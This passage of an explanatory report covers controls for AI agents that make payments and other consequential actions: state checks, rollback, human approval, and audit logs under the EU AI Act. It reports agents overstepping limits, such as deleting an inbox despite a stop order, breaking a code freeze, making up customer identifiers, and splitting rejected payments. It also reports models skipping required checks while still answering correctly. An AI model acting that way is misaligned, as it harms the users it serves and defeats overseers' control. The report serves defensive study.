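Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three ways to decide whether an action should still go ahead when the system may have changed since the agent read it. They tested 16 kinds of IT operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. A global check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version check blocks it if the record's version number has changed. A condition check blocks it only if the facts that justify the action no longer hold. In 1,600 trials with a harmless change, the global check blocked every action, the version check blocked 80% and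 the condition check blocked none. All three blocked the action whenever a change covered by the written conditions made it dangerous. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the version check's rate of needless blocks at a real company could be much lower or higher than 80%.

For the €1,200 payment, the conditions might be that the order is open with at least €1,200 left on it, the supplier's bank account matches the approved record, and the invoice is unpaid. Correcting a typo would not affect any of these conditions.

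The check and the write must happen as one database operation. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change to the record between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of all decisions led to an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. With randomly timed changes the figure was at most 0.2%, so a company could run a faulty check for a long time before noticing. The surrounding program should also keep its own copy of the version number. Using that copy led to no unsafe writes, while relying on the number in the model's proposal led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, because some models had written a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

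A condition check misses dangers that its conditions don't cover. In five further tests of such dangers, such as an approval that had since expired, the condition check let all five actions through, while the version check stopped three. The wholesaler could therefore use condition checks for orders, which change all the time, and version checks for supplier entries, which rarely change and are worth having a clerk review when they do.

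Another option is to let the agent decide whether a change matters. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which several agents work on the same data. When one agent changes something another has read, the second agent gets a notice and repairs only the affected part of its work. In tests, an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notice was relevant in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable for a server setting that the program can restore, but it is far too high for a bank transfer.

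Older database methods work poorly for slow agents. One method locks every record an agent has read until its task ends, which can block everyone else for minutes. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, this was only 4% faster than running the agents one after another. Another method, which restarts an agent's whole task after a conflict, was 7% slower than running them in turn and used 83% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). The wholesaler can avoid most of this by locking the order only during the final check and commit, which take a fraction of a second.

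### Staging, commit and reversal

A queue of staged actions lets the program check a whole task before any of it takes effect. In *Cordon*, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), the agent's changes first go into a private copy of the files, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other external effects wait in an outbox. The program then checks everything together, using a record of which results went into which later steps. Finally, it either applies the changes and releases the outbox, or discards both.

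For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and drafts a message to the team on call. Each step is normal, but together they may leak the key. Validating the whole task would also catch the three €1,900 payments for one invoice, each of which passes a check on its own.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks with violations of this kind. It stopped all 45 before commit, while stand-ins for existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14. The researchers designed the tasks around the kind of failure Cordon targets, so the result gives little indication of how common such failures are.

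Some steps will still go wrong after commit, so the program needs a way to undo them. It should work out how during preparation, because the old value may be gone later. In CoAgent, each tool registers the reverse of a write before the write runs. For a change to a server's configuration, the reverse is to restore the previous configuration.

A payment task then has three segments. In the prepare segment, the program runs the checks and stores the reverse of each step. In the execute segment, it reserves €1,200 of the order's budget, sends the payment, marks the invoice as paid and emails the supplier. If a step fails, the reverse segment undoes the completed steps, starting with the latest. For example, if the bank accepts the payment but rejects it an hour later, the program reopens the invoice and then frees the reserved budget. It cannot unsend the email and has to send a correction,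 so the program should email the supplier only after the bank's final confirmation.

If the money has gone to the wrong supplier, the wholesaler can only compensate for the error, by asking for the money back or deducting it from that supplier's next invoice. Compensation is also a consequential action and needs its own checks. If the program makes the deduction twice, it underpays the supplier by €1,200.

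### A payment that times out

Suppose every check passes and the program sends the €1,200, but the bank's reply doesn't arrive within 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the bank, it may still be waiting there, or the payment may have gone through and the reply got lost. If the program passes a bare error message to the model, the agent may well try again, and the supplier could receive €2,400.

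Lyu and colleagues explain that repeating a write is harmless if it sets a value, but produces a duplicate if it creates something new. If an agent sets a supplier's payment terms to 30 days and then does so again, the terms are still 30 days, but if it repeats the step that creates a payment, it makes two payments.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. For this payment it might be 212-INV7731-1, which combines the supplier number, the invoice number without its hyphen and the instalment number. The program has to build the key from the invoice and store it before sending anything. If each attempt got a new key, the bank would treat a retry as a new payment.

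With the key in place, the invented timeout might go like this.

| Time | What the program does | Payment status |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Stores the payment and its key in the outbox | Ready |
| 10:00:01 | Sends the payment to the bank | Sent |
| 10:00:31 | Gets no reply, blocks other payments for this invoice and tells the agent that the result is unknown | Unknown |
| 10:01:00 | Asks the bank about the key, but the bank's system is down | Unknown |
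| 10:05:00 | Asks again and learns that the payment went through at 10:00:02 | Confirmed |
| 10:05:01 | Marks the invoice as paid and releases the email to the supplier | Finished |

If the bank had no record of the key at 10:05, the program could send the payment again with the same key, provided the bank promises to honour keys for at least that long. If the bank supports neither keys nor lookups, the payment should stay blocked until a clerk has checked the account. Cordon follows a similar rule after a crash, resending an external action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

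A key cannot catch a duplicate payment made without it, for example if a clerk pays INV-7731 by hand on the bank's website during the outage. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in a check that looked for a marker instead of the effect itself. It missed changes that someone else had made without the marker. Before any retry, the program should also search for every payment to supplier 212 that mentions this invoice or has the same amount.

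### What happens after a block

The low rates of safe success mentioned in the first section come from *The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026). *The Verifier Tax* tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service requests. One version of the agent acted directly. Another added a planner and a verifier that could reject an action, and a third also gave the verifier the company's safety rules. The same model played every role in each run. Each model attempted every task three times with each version, for a total of 2,970 runs.

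A success counted as safe only if the agent broke no rules along the way. The table compares the version without a verifier to the version whose verifier had the rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
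| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, task type and design, and 5.3% in the other. Yet the verifier stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Sah and colleagues refer to 94% of episodes, meaning whole runs, in their introduction and conclusion, but their results section defines the figure as the chance that the verifier stops a forbidden proposal. The figure therefore counts actions, and a single run can add three successful blocks to it and still end in a violation.

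Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. But safe success was already near zero in the runs without a verifier, which suggests a simpler cause. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. The verifier had instructions to approve every customer search, even though these searches often broke the rules, because an agent needs them to establish who the customer is. Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a check in code that each identifier appeared in an earlier result, much like the wholesaler's argument check.

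The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as acting directly. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. In a separate test on the retail tasks, allowing more than 30 turns brought no further gain.

The verifier also did not fail closed. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway so that the run could continue. This happened in 28 runs, under 1.5% of those with a verifier, and ending those runs as failures would have removed only one success. The flaw hardly affects the study's results, but in a payment system the same design would send money after three rejections. The wholesaler's program should hand such a case to a clerk.

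Larger models may recover better from a block. The evidence on checking agents' actions is generally weak. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the field's nine main claims on GRADE, a scale that medical reviewers use. Seven claims got the lowest rating, Very Low, which means further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The other two got Moderate, and none got High.

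Some evidence suggests that agents do better when a gate gives them a permitted alternative to a blocked action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

More informative error messages can also reduce unsafe retries. Zheng and colleagues blocked four small models in situations where no retry was safe. When the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried again after 48% of blocks. Including the current record instead reduced this to 27%. Also reporting that a condition had failed reduced it to 5%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. So if the order has only €900 left, the wholesaler's gate should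 return that figure with the reason for the block and an option to send the invoice to the accounts team.

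## Making human approval catch errors

When the gate sends an invoice to the accounts team, the outcome depends on whether a clerk notices any errors in it. The earlier threshold for asking a person used an invented catch rate of 80%. Researchers who planted errors for reviewers to find have often measured much lower rates.

### How often reviewers miss a planted error

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. In each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers,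 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product and was announcing the automated check as its new default. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the check. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that constant confirmation does not work, but points out that the check still misses 11% of the commands. Adding human review would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

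Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

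The average covers all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases where they occurred, the loss in those cases was about twice the average. The trial had no group without AI advice and no untrained group, so it cannot show whether such advice is worse than none or how much the training helped.

Experience partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

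Both medical studies planted far more errors than a useful tool would make, and neither took place in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which a classifier could not tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure how many wrong suggestions the physicians would have caught.

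Knowing about the risks of agents may not make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures could differ.

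### Reviewing fewer payments more closely

Suppose a larger company uses the same agent to make 400 payments a day, and 4 of them are wrong. A clerk who reviews them all in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the clerk catches 40% of the errors at that pace, 2.4 wrong payments a day get through on average.

Now suppose that software flags 40 payments and that these include 3 of the 4 errors. The clerk has 12 minutes for each and catches 90% of the errors among them. The clerk misses 0.3 errors, and the unflagged error goes out without review, so 1.3 get through. In general, if there are $E$ errors, the flags cover a share $f$ of them and the clerk catches a share $c$ of those, the number that get through is

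$$E(1 - fc).$$

The improvement depends on both shares.

| What the clerk reviews | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 payments | 4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 40 flagged payments | 3 | 90% | 1.3 |
| 40 flagged payments, clerk no more careful than before | 3 | 40% | 2.8 |
| 40 flagged payments, poor flagging | 1 | 90% | 3.1 |

If the clerk catches 90% of the flagged errors, selective review is better only if the flags cover more than 44% of all errors. If the flags cover 75% of all errors, the clerk must catch more than 53% of the flagged ones. The flagging also has to keep working when the errors change. For example, a fraudster who learns that the software flags new bank accounts may take over an old one.

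Some evidence suggests that fewer requests do not automatically make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but this group's rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The experiment does not directly test the invoice scheme, because Yan's rules sorted actions by type and did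 not flag suspicious ones, but it does show that the 90% in the calculation needs to be measured.

The company can measure the clerk's catch rate by planting false invoices among the flagged ones, as long as the program blocks them even if the clerk approves them. If the clerk catches 90 of 100, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. To estimate how many errors go unflagged, the company needs to review a random sample of unflagged payments. A daily sample of 36 of the 360 unflagged payments would include about one error every ten working days, so a useful estimate would take months. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes both methods in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

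### What the approver has to see

Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request that doesn't explain what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

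For an invoice of €8,400, the wholesaler's clerk might see the following request. All details are invented.

| Part of the request | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay €8,400 once, today |
| Target | Supplier 305, with the full account number and the date it last changed |
| Reason for review | Above the €2,000 limit, and €600 more than the order |
| Evidence | The order, delivery note, invoice and past payments, opened from the company's own systems |
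| What cannot be undone | After settlement, the company depends on the recipient or the bank to get the money back |
| Choices | Approve, reject this payment, or stop all payments for this invoice |

The program must tie the approval to these values. If the account number changes before the money leaves, the clerk has to see the request again. The last two choices differ because an agent whose payment is rejected once may try again with three smaller payments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend such a distinction after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

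Evidence can also mislead the reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had first been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the assistant, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the physicians themselves judged whether a source gave support, harder questions may account for part of the gap. The result is still a reason to show the reviewer the original documents and not only passages the agent has selected.

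A warning from a separate source may help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which was wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of ratings from three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it cannot separate their effects. A green light on a wrong answer could also mislead reviewers, as a convincing citation can.

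### Time, authority and silence

Even with a good screen, a clerk needs enough time to review each payment and the authority to reject it. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends that two people independently check decisions with serious effects. Under these recommendations, a clerk at the wholesaler could stop all payments after finding two suspicious account changes. A manager who rewarded clerks for the number of invoices they clear would undermine the control.

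If nobody answers an approval request, the approval step should fail closed like any other check. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes an approval step that counts a timeout as a refusal. Similarly, when Claude Code runs unattended, it denies calls that need approval unless the operator has allowed them in advance (Anthropic, *Permission modes*).

An urgent request also needs a deadline and a second recipient. If the first clerk has not answered by noon, the wholesaler's program could send the request to another clerk, and if there is still no answer by three o'clock, to the finance manager. The payment stays in the queue throughout, and the agent gets a message that the decision is pending. For a hospital's antibiotic order, the deadline might be a matter of minutes, and the next step might be a call to the doctor on duty.

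### Actions, plans, interruptions and later review

Only approval before each action lets a person see the final details while the action can still be stopped. It suits rare, high-stakes actions because the reviewer's attention declines with repetition.

Instead of approving each action, a person can approve a plan, such as "pay these 60 invoices on Friday". People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections may concern the approach rather than a danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. Payment details still need a fresh check before each payment, because a supplier's bank details may change between the approval and Friday.

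Someone who can interrupt an agent can let it work while they watch, and experienced users seem to prefer this. In Anthropic's usage data, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users gave it more autonomy. Interruption works only if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to react. A person can stop a batch of 60 payments after the third, but not a single transfer that takes a second.

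An instruction to stop may fail, as the code freeze did at Replit. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable stop button therefore cuts off the agent's access to its tools.

Review after the fact takes the least effort per action and can reveal patterns, such as a supplier raising its prices by 1% a month. It usually comes too late to prevent a first loss, so the wholesaler uses it only for drafts and the very small payments it checks once a month.

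### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. High-risk systems are either safety components or products covered by certain EU product laws, or systems for listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An agent that only pays suppliers probably fits neither category.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

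- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses can be exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

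Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum rate for catching errors. Its clause on automation bias refers only to awareness, although Wu and colleagues found no evidence that awareness of incidents is associated with closer review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn that providers may treat the clause as a duty to display a notice, and argue that it should be read as requiring effective measures. They add that the duty falls on providers, while the organisation using the system controls workload and working conditions. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a separate duty for those organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

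### Protection or blame

Some critics think human approval mainly provides someone to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour shift. It calls this person a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who is blamed for a failure they lacked the power or information to prevent. The book argues that the organisation remains legally accountable whatever the reviewer approves, but notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the two.

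An experiment with a simulated delivery drone supports part of this criticism. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to choose an action whenever the drone got into trouble. An AI system left them all six possible actions, or only four, two or one. Those with one option felt less responsible when the drone crashed at the end. They had made better decisions until then, but only because the AI always left the correct action available. They added almost nothing to safety, although an accident report could still have named them as the people in charge.

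Approval does stop some harm. People who approved each action in Yan's experiment blocked more overreach than those with standing rules. When physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues had a correct answer and received wrong advice, they kept their answer in about 65% of cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A reviewer may also know facts that no software has recorded, such as a supplier going out of business last week.

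Regulators tend to treat human oversight as useful but insufficient. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of privacy regulators, warns that oversight cannot make up for a fundamentally flawed system. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that organisations should not use it to deflect accountability.

The disagreement is partly about badly designed approval, and a company can test its own process by planting errors. If clerks miss most of them, their approval offers little protection, and the company should lower the agent's limits or improve the review before relying on it. Suppose a clerk has 72 seconds and a screen that does not show a changed bank account, and approves a €60,000 payment to a thief. Whoever designed the review is at fault. If the clerk had 12 minutes and a clear warning about the account, it is fair to ask why the payment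 was approved, but the company is still accountable to the supplier it has not paid.

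## Keeping a record that shows why each action was taken

If a clerk approves a payment to a thief, the wholesaler will want to know what the clerk could see at the time. Unless the program stored a copy of the request, the wholesaler must rely on people's memories. An action is traceable if someone who was not involved can later establish what the agent read, which rule and model version applied, who approved the action, what the program executed and what resulted.

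*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that trade securities, similarly proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. None of the studies it covers recorded everything needed to do this.

### One payment, field by field

A decision record stores the evidence, rule, approval and result for one action. The table shows one for the €8,400 payment to supplier 305 that needed a clerk's approval. The last column compares the record with an ordinary tool log, which typically holds the name of each tool, its input and output, and the time. All details are invented.

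| Field | Content for this payment | In an ordinary tool log? |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Case 2291, invoice INV-8102 | Often missing |
| Proposed action | Pay €8,400 to supplier 305, with the full account number | Yes |
| What the agent read | Invoice, order, delivery note and supplier entry, with the version and reading time of each | Partly, usually without versions |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, prompt version and settings | Often only the model's name |
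| Rule | Payment policy 14, clauses on the €2,000 limit and on differences from the order | No |
| Checks | Account unchanged, no earlier payment found, amount €600 above order | No |
| Approval | Approved by clerk 17 at 10:42, six minutes after opening the request, with a copy of the screen | No |
| Clerk's reason | Purchasing confirmed a €600 freight charge by phone | No |
| Execution | Sent at 10:43 with key 305-INV8102-1 | Yes |
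| Result | Bank's confirmation and the matching line on its statement | Only the bank's first reply |
| Agent's explanation | "The difference is a freight charge", labelled as the model's statement | Sometimes |

Recording the exact model version matters because a vendor can update a hosted model without the customer changing anything. The policy clause is also needed because a name alone does not explain a decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes a record that includes the clauses behind each decision, along with links to the original request and the records of any other agents involved.

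*Brain API* (2026) compared a full decision record with the log of an ordinary checker that admits or rejects requests. Of six questions an auditor might ask, all six could be answered from the full record and an average of two from the log. Two of the questions concern alternatives that such a checker never receives, so the result partly reflects the choice of questions.

The wholesaler also needs records of payments that did not happen. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proposes a design in which agents can only suggest changes and a single component decides on them. That component writes one log entry per decision, and for each refusal it names the rule that the change would have broken. If the agent tried three smaller payments after a rejection, the log would show those attempts.

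### Two record formats from health care

Health care has a standard format for much of this information, called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR, published by the standards organisation HL7, divides health data into entries called resources, such as a laboratory result or a medication order. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes how health systems map their own data to standards like FHIR and attach machine-readable provenance so that others can audit it.

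An AuditEvent resource describes an event in a system, including a failed attempt, while a Provenance resource describes where a particular version of some data came from. Suppose an agent reads a patient's allergy list and drafts an antibiotic order at 14:02, and a physician signs the order at 14:06.

| Question | AuditEvent for saving the draft | Provenance for the signed order |
|---|---|---|
| What is it about? | `action`: create; `entity`: the order | `target`: this version of the order |
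| When? | `recorded`: 14:02 | `recorded`: 14:06 |
| Who took part? | `agent`: the AI agent, registered as a device | `agent`: the AI agent as author and the physician as verifier |
| What was it based on? | Usually not given | `entity`: the allergy list; `policy`: a link to the prescribing policy |
| What confirms it? | `outcome`: success; `source`: the system reporting the event | `signature`: the physician's digital signature |

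In both the AuditEvent and Provenance resources, "agent" means any participant, human or not. Reading a patient's allergy list would produce its own AuditEvent but no Provenance, because reading creates no new data.

Many of the fields are optional, and neither resource has a dedicated place for the model's prompt, the result of each check or the screen the physician saw. A hospital would have to add these as extensions or link to a separate decision record.

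### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

The invoice record labels the agent's explanation as the model's statement because plausible text, like the Replit agent's apology, may not describe what led to a decision. Ren and colleagues treat such an explanation as a claim to test and rank it as the weakest kind of evidence, below tool logs, repeated tests and confirmation from outside sources such as a broker.

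Suppose the agent explains a payment by saying that the invoice matched the order, but it had also read an email demanding payment that day. The wholesaler can run the same model version on the same inputs with and without the email, several times each because the same input can produce different results. If the agent proposes the payment only when the email is included, the email affected the decision, even though the agent left it out of its explanation. The test measures the effect of one input and does not give a full account of the model's reasons.

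### Right answers without the required checks

A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four models on written business procedures, including one for verifying companies that want to become customers. In one version, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released each step only after the model had reported a result for the previous one.

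When the prompt included the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers on the verification tasks came from runs that had skipped most of the prescribed tools. The table gives the counts for 90 tasks.

| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, skipped most tools | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, skipped most tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
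| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters write that the models produced these answers without running any of the prescribed tools. But their measure counts any run that used fewer than half of the expected tools, so some runs may have used a few.

Releasing one step at a time almost eliminated the skipping, but every model also gave fewer correct answers, and DeepSeek's total fell by more than half. For the other three models, the number of correct answers backed by at least half of the tools rose, from 37 to 54 for Kimi. A company can defend those answers to an auditor, whereas an agent that accepts a genuine business without checking it might also accept a convincing fake.

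The improvement is partly due to the design, because the server withholds the next step until the model reports on the current one. The measure also doesn't account for whether the model used the right inputs or used the results. Under a stricter measure, which required the model to use every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse with step-by-step delivery across all the procedures. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and reduced accuracy on some branching procedures, where a model may need to look ahead.

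The step reports helped the researchers find a fault in one of the procedures. In pilot runs on customer-service tasks, step-by-step delivery scored 14 percentage points lower than the full prompt. The reports showed that the procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Reversing the two checks reduced the gap to 4 points.

However, the model writes these reports, so they are also claims that need checking. The wholesaler's program should compare them with the tool log and block a payment if the agent reports checking the delivery note but the log has no record of the agent reading it.

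### Detecting changed and missing entries

A record is weak evidence if someone can alter it unnoticed. The usual safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. The program stores each entry $e_i$ with a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two texts.

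Suppose entry 41 holds the clerk's approval, entry 42 the request to the bank and entry 43 the bank's confirmation. If someone changes the amount in entry 41, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 42. Someone with full control of the database could still recompute every hash from 41 onwards. The wholesaler can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside accountant, who can detect a rewritten chain.

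A chain can also lose its newest entries and still pass verification. If a crash erases entry 43, entries 41 and 42 still match each other. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a system designed to prevent such losses. The system saves each decision before giving the agent an answer, and returns an error if it cannot save. Shaw caused crashes, network failures and other faults in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached the requesting program was missing from the chain. For comparison, Shaw changed a setting so that the database reported entries as saved before they were on disk. Crashes in five runs then lost seven decisions, and every chain still passed verification.

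Shaw ran the tests on one laptop and did not test power loss. The result also depends on configuration, because by default the product lets an action go ahead if the decision service does not answer, and records that it ran without a decision. An operator who wants the product to block the action instead has to change that setting.

Saving each decision first slows the system, but not enough to matter to the wholesaler. The system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer. Even at 20 decisions per invoice, it would handle a month of the wholesaler's decisions in less than six minutes.

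A recorded decision does not prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a record but never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline. The wholesaler therefore needs separate entries for the decision and the bank's result. If the bank's result is missing, the payment's status is unknown.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks and let both the provider and the organisation using the system monitor it. The article lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification.

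Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, as Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) explain in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the wording of these three articles. The current dates are:

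- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness
- 2 August 2028 for safety components and products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I

A system on the market before the date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change significantly.

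Companies also lack detailed official standards to follow. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Article 19 sets a minimum of six months but allows other periods under data protection law, according to the text from the Future of Life Institute. A full record of what an agent read may contain names, bank details or medical information. Keeping it for years helps to investigate fraud that is discovered late, but a leak would then expose more people.

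A hash chain makes deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the link to the next one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes records that contain mostly identifiers, labels and hashes, with the full content stored elsewhere. The wholesaler could then delete an old email without breaking the chain. A reviewer could no longer read the email, but could still check whether the supplier's copy was identical to the one the agent read.

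A hash can still reveal personal data. Someone could find the account number behind a hash by hashing every plausible number until one matches. To prevent this, the program can add a long random value to the data before hashing, store that value with the content, and delete both together.

### What an auditor would look for

An auditor of the wholesaler's agent would look for these failures in particular:

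- payments on the bank statement with no decision record
- decisions with no result, or gaps in the numbering of entries
- tool logs that nobody can link to a case, a fault that an internal audit found in the consumer-credit system Guda and colleagues describe
- a policy version that was out of date on the day of the decision
- approvals given after the payment, or for a different amount or account
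- explanations that mention a check for which there is no tool call
- permissions that the agent's task does not require

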